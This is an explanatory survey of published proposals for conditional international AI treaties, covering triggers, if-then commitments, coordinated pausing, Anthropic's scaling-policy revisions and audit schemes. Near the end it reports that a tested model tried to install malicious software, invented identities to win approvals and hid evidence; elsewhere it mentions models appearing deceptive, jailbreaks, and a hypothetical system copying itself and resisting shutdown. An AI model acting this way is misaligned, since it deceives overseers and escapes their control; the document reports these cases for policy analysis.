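# Published proposals for conditional international AI treaties, 2023–2026

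## What makes an AI treaty conditional

A conditional AI treaty is an agreement between states whose main obligations begin or end only when a stated condition holds. For example, governments might agree today to halt the training of the largest AI systems if one ever escapes its developer's control, but continue as before until then. Since 2023, think tanks, academics, campaign groups and staff of AI companies have published drafts of such treaties, as well as drafts that would restrict AI from the day of signature. None of these authors can bind a state, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that the political will does not exist for their own version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full treaty text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

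Conditions are attractive because they let people who disagree about AI sign the same text. Holden Karnofsky made this case in a 2024 primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated protective measure if an AI system shows a stated capability. Someone who expects the capability next year expects to need the measure soon, while someone who thinks it will never come expects the promise to require little more than testing. Karnofsky wrote mainly about promises by companies, and the treaty drafts apply the idea to states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects the reasons for this from earlier writers: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance takes cooperation; the harms would cross borders; and states that compete without an agreement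 may neglect safety.

### What the drafts measure and what they fear

Most drafts distinguish large AI projects from small ones by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which rules apply, such as 10²⁴. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and outsiders can observe compute fairly well because it depends on specialised chips that few companies make.

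Compute remains a rough measure of capability. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether to count only a model's initial training or also its later refinement and use. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, and Scher and colleagues work with an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. If that holds, a threshold left unchanged for three years would allow models that would have needed 27 times as much compute when it was set.

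An AI safety institute (AISI), such as the UK AI Security Institute, is a public body that tests advanced AI models. In early 2025 the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had such institutes or similar bodies. China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did comparable work. The lack of an official Chinese institute matters for any draft treaty that gives these institutes a role in decisions and needs China as a party.

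Most of the drafts address the danger of loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Several authors expect this to come from automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. If those better systems then build even better ones, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could, in months or a few years, produce superintelligence (ASI), which is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks.

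A treaty cannot easily use that last definition, because nobody can safely build a superintelligence to check whether it qualifies. To avoid this problem, the proposed treaty defines ASI as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits is aimed at ASI. Inspectors therefore have to look for compute and paperwork, which is more manageable.

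### Five parts of a conditional clause

A workable conditional clause has five parts: a trigger, a body that declares it, an activated obligation, a means of verification and an exit condition. The following clause is invented, and simpler than anything a diplomat would accept:

> If the AI safety institutes of any two parties find that an AI system has copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control and resisted shutdown for 48 hours, every party shall within 14 days halt all training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP on its territory. Inspectors from other parties may visit any large data centre to confirm the halt. The halt ends when the same institutes find that developers can reliably shut down systems of that kind.

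| Part | What it settles | In the invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event, measurement or official finding brings the obligation into force | A system copies itself and resists shutdown for 48 hours |
| Declaring body | Who decides that the trigger has occurred | The safety institutes of any two parties |
| Activated obligation | What the parties must then do | Halt training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP within 14 days |
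| Verification | How each party learns whether the others comply | Visits to large data centres |
| Exit condition | When the restriction ends | Institutes find that developers can reliably shut such systems down |

The obvious fault in this trigger is that it takes effect only after a disaster. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the obligation starts when tests suggest that a capability is near, before it is clearly present. This produces more false alarms, because the tests are crude. His example is an AI model that could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers ask the model easier questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails them is probably harmless in this respect, but one that passes may still be useless to an attacker. Testers can also miss an ability because they prompted the model badly, or credit the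 model with an ability it lacks because it had memorised the answers.

Someone has to decide whether such evidence meets the treaty's condition. If one institute can decide alone, a single mistaken or politically pressured body can stop a large part of the world's AI industry. If every institute must agree, the state whose company is furthest ahead can block the finding. Requiring any two institutes to agree is a compromise with no deeper justification. The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, writing in TIME in November 2024, proposed leaving the judgement to the AI safety institutes, arguing that they know how to test models and are independent of the private laboratories. It admitted that deciding how close is too close would remain difficult.

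Meeting the condition can trigger a halt or other obligations. In Karnofsky's scheme, it triggers a requirement for safeguards, such as security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model, and development stops only if the safeguards are not ready in time.

Verification has to begin before the trigger is met, because inspectors cannot confirm that a data centre has stopped training if they do not know where it is. Scher and colleagues argue that finding data centres requires searching for existing chips as well as registering new ones. Authorities could use customs records, satellite and infrared images, electricity data and on-site inspections. So even a treaty that restricts nothing at first would have to impose some duties from the first day, including declaring facilities, tracking chips and admitting testers.

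The exit condition is the part that drafters can most easily leave vague. The essay in TIME proposes a numerical threshold that is close to an exit condition. Laboratories could keep developing general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of loss of control was below, for example, 0.002% a year, a figure taken from nuclear reactors. No accepted method exists for calculating this risk for an AI model because, as Scholefield and colleagues report, current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. But without an agreed exit condition, a halt meant to be temporary has no set end, and a government that expects this may refuse to sign.

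### Three meanings of "conditional"

Writers on AI agreements use the word for three different arrangements.

A treaty can be conditional because it contains a dormant obligation, which takes effect only when a specified event occurs. The best-known draft with "conditional" in its name, the Existential Risk Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty, is of this kind. The Observatory describes it as a proposal to pause AI when AI safety institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable. Until then, developers can continue their work, subject to testing.

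A reciprocal promise binds only if rivals also sign. It may contain no trigger based on the state of AI, in which case the restriction can apply as soon as they sign, however harmless AI is at the time. Scher and colleagues explain why a government might insist on such a promise. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Companies have the same worry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI complained of having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

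A ban is conditional if it lasts only until a condition is met. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Scher and colleagues drafted treaty articles based on that demand. Their candidate conditions for lifting the ban include years of demonstrated success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and strong controls on misuse.

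A dormant obligation and a ban with an exit differ in practice when experts cannot agree, as is usually the case at present. Development continues under a dormant obligation, because someone must show danger before anything stops, whereas a ban with an exit stays in force until someone shows safety. The same voting rule can therefore have opposite effects. Scher and colleagues propose a joint council for the United States and China that acts only by consensus, so disagreement leaves their treaty's restrictions in place. In a treaty with a dormant obligation, the same council would let either country permanently block the obligation from taking effect.

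A treaty may combine these arrangements. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, for example, would create a dormant obligation, and its proposers also want at least the United States and China to join.

All three differ from a standing rule whose threshold developers have already passed on the day of signing. Such a rule can also be written with an "if" (if a training run exceeds a set number of FLOP, the state must forbid it), but so can a speed limit, which is not a conditional agreement. Scher and colleagues' draft sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. By their own figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The treaty would ban new runs of that size as soon as it took effect, so only its exit terms are conditional.

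A useful test is to ask what a party must change as soon as the treaty takes effect, if nothing else has changed. Under a standing rule, its developers must stop certain training runs. Under a dormant obligation, they must prepare, declare and submit to tests. A compute cap set well above the largest existing model is a borderline case. It restricts nobody until developers want to train larger models, so it works much like a dormant obligation triggered by a developer's plan to exceed the cap. A FLOP figure alone therefore does not classify a draft. In the invented clause, 10²⁵ FLOP only determines which runs must stop after a different kind of trigger.

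### Treaty, framework convention, declaration

Scholefield and colleagues survey several legal forms these arrangements can take. One is a treaty, which is a source of international law and binds the states that ratify it. A treaty can have two or more parties, and some proposers think a two-party treaty is more feasible in the short term.

A framework convention is a treaty in which the parties first agree on broad aims and general duties, then settle the specifics in later agreements called protocols. Examples include the UN climate convention and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States could use this form to agree now that a trigger should exist and negotiate later what it is. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour framework conventions for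 AI but see a risk that the text stays too broad, so they advise drafters to list the protocols in advance, with dates for negotiating them.

A political declaration creates no legal duty. Lawyers class it as soft law, along with voluntary codes and recommendations. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment expect short-term progress to take this form, because the United States, China and the EU pursue different policies and ratification is slow. A declaration can state a trigger as clearly as a treaty can, but it is probably poorly suited to a dormant obligation. Years may pass before the trigger is met, and the government that then has to halt its own companies may not be the one that made the promise.

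### The main proposals by date

Some entries below are not treaties at all, but calls or company proposals that shaped the debate over them.

- March 2023: More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts ask laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months, a letter described in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.
- November 2023: Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, written with Akash Wasil, proposes a standing ban on AI development above an agreed amount of compute.
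- 2023–2024: Further drafts set compute thresholds for regulation between 10²³ FLOP (Tolga Bilge) and 10²⁵ FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI).
- 2024: *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors, includes a ban on AI that improves AI.
- November 2024: The Existential Risk Observatory proposes the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.
- March 2025: Scholefield and colleagues publish the longer version, in which safety institutes can find a risk unacceptable and states must then pause the model's development.
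- June 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs beyond a critical threshold.
- September 2025: The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree on AI behaviours and uses to forbid in all circumstances.
- October 2025: The Statement on Superintelligence demands a prohibition with two exit conditions.
- November 2025: Scher and colleagues publish their draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence.
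- September 2026: Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calls for slower AI development and OpenAI's Sam Altman agrees, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*; Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.
- October 2026: More than two dozen researchers propose a training pause of perhaps ten years, enforced by making only chips that run existing models.
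- 22 November 2026: OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asks developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they need before each capability threshold, an essay summarised in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).
- 30 November 2026: OpenAI proposes evolving limits on superintelligence, and Amodei outlines legislation with a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before powerful new models help to build their successors, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports.

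## If-then commitments between states

In AI policy, the idea of obligations that take effect only after a trigger began with promises that companies made about their own models. Transformer, an AI news site, credits the idea to METR (a nonprofit that works on tests for AI models), the researcher Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and the UK government. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky works through one such promise from start to finish. His example could bind a single developer, but governments would have to settle the same questions before signing a similar agreement.

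### One commitment, step by step

Karnofsky starts with the risk that AI could help more people make chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the training to make one, and fewer still want to use one. An AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that training available to anyone with access to the model.

He then defines a tripwire, the capability that would create the risk. A model reaches the tripwire when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His footnotes specify that the person has a college education, no deep expertise in the subject, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and that a substantial chance means, for instance, more than 10%. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

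The developer needs two protections because there are two ways to get the advice. Users can jailbreak a model by phrasing requests so that it answers what it was trained to refuse. The developer may therefore offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to jailbreak it. Anyone who obtains the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can remove the refusals altogether, so the developer must also store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot provide these protections should neither deploy the model nor keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development once tests showed that the model was approaching the tripwire.

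Nobody can run the ideal test, in which novices would try to build the weapon with the model's help. Karnofsky suggests that, besides asking the model easier questions, researchers could set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen, though this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert answer novices' questions by chat in place of the model. The transcripts would show at which steps advice helps most, and researchers could turn them into quick automated tests.

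Testing also has to happen early enough to act on, which is the reason for Karnofsky's buffer. Anthropic specified the size of such a buffer in its first policy, in September 2023. It promised to test a model each time its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and it aimed to make the tests trigger at one-sixth of the level it considered dangerous. A model just below the trigger at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5. Thirteen months later, the company removed the sixfold figure because the science of testing could not support a precise buffer.

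### From one developer to the whole industry

A developer that pauses alone leaves its rivals free to build the same thing. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that one failed test should stop everyone working on similar models. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Testers examine the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
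2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

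The paper describes four versions, which differ mainly in who holds the power. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) later assessed the risk that each version would break US antitrust law. An agreement between competitors to stop releasing products resembles the output restrictions that courts condemn without considering why the competitors agreed to them.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who allows work to resume | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
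|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | High |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor | Intermediate |
| Pausing required by law | A regulator | The regulator | Largely removed |

Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause credible, such as duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an illegal agreement. Companies therefore need a government's help even if they all want to pause. Alaga and Schuett preferred the mutual auditor as a practical option but thought the law should eventually require pausing, partly because no other version gives an elected government a say.

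*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, was released in 2023, and the final version appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024 with 25 authors, four of them at Chinese universities. It calls on governments to adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows, and to be ready to halt a system's development until adequate protections exist. It proposes if-then commitments by companies only to fill the gap until regulation is complete. The Existential Risk Observatory took up the paper's recommendation for its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, as its essay *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* explains.

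The Science proposal also puts the burden of proof on developers, which a purely dormant obligation would not do. Developers would have to show in advance, with structured arguments called safety cases, that their plans keep risks acceptable. The authors thought sceptics could accept this too, since it is easy to show that a weak system is safe.

One day after the paper appeared, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Zhipu.ai from China and the leading American laboratories, and more joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Bengio welcomed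 the promise to halt.

The full text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is looser than that promise suggests. Companies set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and may change their approach if they explain why. At the summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

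### What became of the company promises

Critics doubted the voluntary versions from the start. *Taking control* (2023), a report written for the UK's first AI safety summit, argued that they would let companies keep racing and that developers should have to give positive evidence of safety. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2024 that voluntary promises were unlikely to keep risks low, and that regulation and probably international coordination would have to follow.

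Anthropic's policy got the furthest in practice. The company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In a February 2026 post, Anthropic (2026) reported that the policy had led its staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the company had activated the stricter protections for the relevant models in May 2025. It also reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that California, New York and the EU had begun to require developers to publish such frameworks.

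But the thresholds proved much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models now passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. Google had a similar near miss in 2025 when, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

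Anthropic gave two further reasons for change: governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to provide some of the protections for more capable models. It cited the research organisation RAND's finding that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause regardless of what others do. The company now promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures,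 it will delay until it can match them. An executive defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The July 2026 edition, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Whether this broke a promise depends on what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky, who supported the change, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim of such policies had been to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that for this purpose it was enough if falling short was embarrassing. But a commenter on the post's LessWrong copy remembered Anthropic employees repeatedly describing the policy as an explicit commitment to which outsiders should hold the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic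 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a question of trust.

Karnofsky's 2024 primer allowed an escape clause if a rival without such commitments came close to building more capable models. But METR's suggested wording for that clause would require the company first to exhaust other ways of reducing the risk, then to say openly that its work was no longer safe and press the authorities to limit every developer. Anthropic made the exception its normal policy, although by its own account the emergency it was meant for had not yet arisen.

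### The argument for states, tested

The argument for if-then commitments between states is that Karnofsky's compromise can also work for governments, which can agree on what to do if a danger arises without agreeing that it is near. A state can also bind every developer on its territory, including those that have made no commitments themselves.

The compromise depends on a sceptical government giving up little by signing. That is less true of states than of companies, because a treaty needs inspections long before any trigger, and some governments will object to foreign inspectors however remote they think the danger is. A more serious problem is that the compromise does little for two governments that both expect powerful AI soon and each hope to have it first. Both expect the treaty's obligations to be triggered, and the one in the lead expects to lose more when they are.

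Agreeing on the response is also difficult. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In a later study, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts disagreed about what companies should do after breaching a threshold. People seem to support pausing in general but disagree about the details, which a treaty would have to specify. Negotiators could limit the problem by agreeing only on a first step, such as stopping the model that failed while testers investigate.

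Even if negotiators can define a trigger, which is itself very difficult, the parties may not be able to tell from the evidence whether a model has met it. Bengio and colleagues warned that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so they asked for large safety margins. When Anthropic's biology results left it unsure, the company applied its safeguards anyway and considered the burden reasonable. A government would find the same caution much harder if it meant halting its largest AI companies.

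Finally, governments would have to keep the promise when it fell due. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments people might have written in 2020, such as to pause if an AI system appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' goals. It argues that models have since done these things, or nearly, and that no pause followed. This is weak evidence at best, since nobody signed those commitments and the author chose the triggers with hindsight. Anthropic did make a real commitment, in its first policy, to treat an early ability of models to replicate and adapt on their own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company made this ability a trigger only for more testing, having decided that, at the level first chosen, it did not require the stricter safeguards. Anthropic may well have been right, but a government could give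 the same explanation to avoid a halt.

Treaties are harder to rewrite than company policies, which makes it harder for states to weaken their commitments in bad faith but also harder to correct a poorly chosen trigger. Anthropic's policy, by comparison, went through nine versions in less than three years. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that releasing risk management measures early and improving them in use may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. States could set the obligation in the treaty and let a technical body update the tests, although whoever controls the tests would largely control when the obligation begins.

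Anthropic's retreat is therefore only weak evidence about what states would do. One of its main reasons was that rivals had made no matching promise, and a treaty could secure one. But Anthropic also struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and an AI safety institute would find this just as hard.

### What a state version must add

A treaty would first need a common test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks, notes that OpenAI did not explain how it had defined its thresholds. Google expected its thresholds to change but gave few details of the analysis behind them. Two states working from such documents could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Sharing tests also carries risks. Alaga and Schuett recommend keeping some of the material private so that developers cannot train models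 to pass, and warn that a careless tester could cause harm while trying to draw out a dangerous ability. Rival governments would have to trust each other or a third party with that material.

States would also need a neutral body to declare that the trigger has been met. Alaga and Schuett noted that a developer who was behind might want to start a pause to catch up, while one who was ahead might start one dishonestly to hold others back. States would have the same temptations. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate, and that countries harmonise their standards of evidence. The neutral body would also need the power to end a pause, or the state that benefited from the pause could prolong it.

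Inspectors would have to check that the deployed model is the one that was tested, as well as whether large data centres are idle. The version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined before its release differed from the one OpenAI deployed. Alaga and Schuett suggest computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the tested model's weights so that the company supplying the computing power could confirm that the deployed model has the same hash. They also warn that developers who keep improving their methods during a pause could produce a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Preventing this would require monitoring research, which is harder to observe than chips.

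Reciprocity depends on such inspections. In June 2026 Felstead reported that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Yet Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions about competitors are met. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that a pause by American companies would be too short for China to catch up, but Scher and colleagues later estimated the American lead at only about six months. A government would therefore want a right to resume if another party cheated. A treaty could keep that right narrow by adapting METR's clause for companies, so that a state could resume only after inspectors had reported the breach and would have to announce publicly that its developers were no longer working safely.

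## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory has published two versions of its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, an essay in Time in November 2024 and a longer paper by Scholefield and colleagues in March 2025. The essay proposes a promise to stop later, while the paper proposes inspections that would start at once, with a power to stop individual models. The Observatory wants the world's AI safety institutes to be the neutral body that declares when the treaty's trigger has been met.

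### The essay: a promise to halt

Under the plan in Time, countries including at least the United States and China would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once the institutes judged that AI was too close to loss of control. Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, considered all existing AI far below the dangerous level, so a government that signed in 2024 would not have had to stop anything. He also exempted systems built for a single task, such as finding new medicines.

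Barten argued against both an immediate global pause and waiting. The campaign group PauseAI wanted the pause, but many people thought it politically unacceptable because human-level AI might be far off and existing AI does good. Barten thought waiting was dangerous because one more breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might bring human-level AI within a few months of training, so the rules had to exist beforehand.

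The Existential Risk Observatory also doubts that safety research could replace a treaty. In the discussion of its paper, it argued that one developer's success in making a powerful AI safe does not stop another from failing. The safe AI would protect people from a rogue AI only if defense is easier than attack, and little research has tested whether it is. A treaty that kept everyone from building unsafe systems would not rely on defense being easier.

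In a podcast interview, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), Barten described the treaty as a cross between an agreement among states and the scaling policies of companies such as Anthropic. He also gave a fuller version of the condition, under which signatories would pause the dangerous training runs if AI came close to posing a serious threat, the institutes judged the risk significant, and nobody had conclusively solved alignment. The last clause implies that the pause could end once alignment was solved. Like Karnofsky, Barten thought that such a condition left sceptics no good reason to refuse.

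### The paper: inspection first

Scholefield and colleagues propose a compute threshold above which developers are subject to oversight, whether or not anyone has found a danger. They leave the institutes to set the threshold, but the drafts they review put it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The leading models had already exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP when the paper appeared.

| | Essay, November 2024 | Paper, March 2025 |
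|---|---|---|
| Duties from the first day | None stated for existing AI | Audits of developers above the threshold, reports from cloud companies, tracking of chips |
| Finding that triggers a pause | AI is too close to loss of control | A particular model poses an unacceptable risk |
| Risks that count | Loss of control | Loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use |
| What stops | Any potentially unsafe training in the signatory countries | Development of that model |

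Almost nothing in the essay's treaty would therefore take effect until it was triggered, while the paper's treaty is mostly regulation that applies from the first day, with a power to pause that stays unused until then. The paper's version weakens Barten's argument to sceptics, because they would have to accept auditors and inspectors immediately. Barten could answer that the extra burden is modest, since he said in the interview that European rules already went fairly far in the same direction.

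The pause became narrower. Under the essay's wording, if the institutes found an American model too dangerous, a Chinese developer with a similar model would also stop. In the later version, that developer could continue until the institutes had ruled on its model too.

Neither version makes clear who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but then require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. If the institutes are unsure, the first wording would require a pause and the second would not. The essay is ambiguous in the same way. It calls for a halt when institutes see danger, but would let laboratories develop more general AI only if they could show that the risk is tiny.

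### Three audits and a power to pause

The paper proposes three mandatory audits for every developer above the threshold. The model audit would consist of tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Public bodies would carry out at least part of this audit at intervals during development, with access to the model's answers and some or all of its inner workings. A security audit would check how well the developer protects the model from theft.

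The governance audit would examine how the developer assesses risks and prepares for emergencies, and whether its staff put safety first, which the nuclear industry calls safety culture. The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses safety culture by visiting plants, reading documents and interviewing employees. Accredited private firms could do the security and governance audits, which other high-risk industries already undergo.

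The institutes would set and revise the compute threshold, decide how to count compute and approve the timing of tests, and they could demand safety cases from developers. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones. Unlike several other drafts, it would make no exception for an international research laboratory. The paper's abstract gives the institutes authority to pause development, but its recommendations leave enforcement, including the pause itself, to the states, so an institute that declared a model too dangerous would depend on a government to stop it.

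The recommendations contain no voting rule for the institutes, and one would be hard to write. Scholefield and colleagues report that, because of security clearance requirements, an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. The institutes would then have to accept one another's results. China and the United States would each rely on the other's institute to find fault with models from companies that the institute's own government wants to succeed.

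The authors separate what governments could do soon from what needs research. The near-term measures include security and governance audits, requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much compute they use, and requiring AI companies to report harmful incidents. The authors hope that incident reports will build support for a treaty, since people may respond only to concrete harm.

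Research is still needed on how to count compute, where to set the threshold, and how to build chips that reveal their location and the kind of work they are doing. The paper ranks customs and financial records as the most feasible ways to check compliance, and devices built into chips as the least. The pause also depends on better model tests, which still need research. A treaty signed now could therefore be used to check how carefully a company works long before tests could reliably show whether its model is dangerous.

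### What a risk of 0.002% a year would mean

The limit that the essay in Time suggests for the risk of loss of control, 0.002% a year, is one chance in 50,000. It applies to each model, so the total risk grows with the number of models and the time they run. Fifty models running for ten years make 500 model-years. If each model only just meets the limit and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss of control is

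1 − (1 − 0.00002)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%.

Ten times as many models would raise the chance of at least one failure from about 1% to nearly 10%. The risks are probably not independent, because developers use similar methods and may make the same mistakes. Shared flaws would lower the 1% figure somewhat but make it more likely that several models fail together.

Barten took the figure from nuclear reactors, but Scholefield and colleagues cite an American regulator's goal of less than 0.01% a year for reactor core damage, five times as high. At that rate, the same 50 models would have about a 5% chance of at least one failure in ten years. The two figures may refer to different kinds of accident, since core damage does not always release much radiation. Either way, an acceptable limit for a reactor may be far too loose for an event that Barten thinks could end in human extinction.

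No current test could show that a model meets the limit. If testers relied only on watching models, they would need about 150,000 model-years without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.002% a year. With 50 models, that would take 3,000 years. Reactor engineers avoid such a wait by estimating how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, then calculating how often enough of them would fail together to cause an accident. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the steps by which an AI system might escape control.

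Simulated trials are much faster, but they are informative only if they resemble the conditions in which the model will be used. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a prompt can significantly alter a model's results, and that nobody can anticipate every way AI could cause harm.

Doubts about the method would add more to a regulator's assessment of the risk than the estimate itself. If a regulator receives an estimate of 0.002% a year, exactly the limit, but sees a 5% chance that the method understates the risk a thousandfold, it should put the model's average risk at about 0.1% a year, some fifty times the limit.

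For now, a developer's best argument is that its model lacks the abilities it would need to escape control. The UK institute has helped to publish an outline of such an argument for cyberattacks. This kind of argument doesn't give the risk as a percentage, and it fails once a model has those abilities, which may already be the case for some models. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that when the UK institute tested Anthropic's Mythos, the model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get people to approve its actions and tried to hide the evidence, all without being specifically told to.

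If a treaty applied the 0.002% figure literally, it would effectively ban further general-purpose AI, because no developer could show that its model qualified. The figure is more useful as a statement of how safe such AI ought to be. The institutes would have to use their judgement to make the actual decision.

### Could the institutes declare a trigger?

Showing danger is easier than showing safety, so the institutes might do better under the looser reading of the paper, which requires them to find an unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that testers first ask what evidence would persuade policymakers to act, then design tests to produce it. However, Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, said in November 2026 that no standard process existed for testing the safety of AI agents acting in the real world, according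 to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*.

The essay relies on the institutes' independence from private laboratories. But a body that can stop a country's leading companies also needs independence from that country's government, and the American institute has little. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a unit of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, many of them on models with weakened safeguards, according to an announcement under its name at the time, CAISI. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the agreements behind these evaluations as voluntary.

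No law obliges anyone to act on CAISI's results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the US government's 2026 decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, even though the centre had the relevant expertise. The decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

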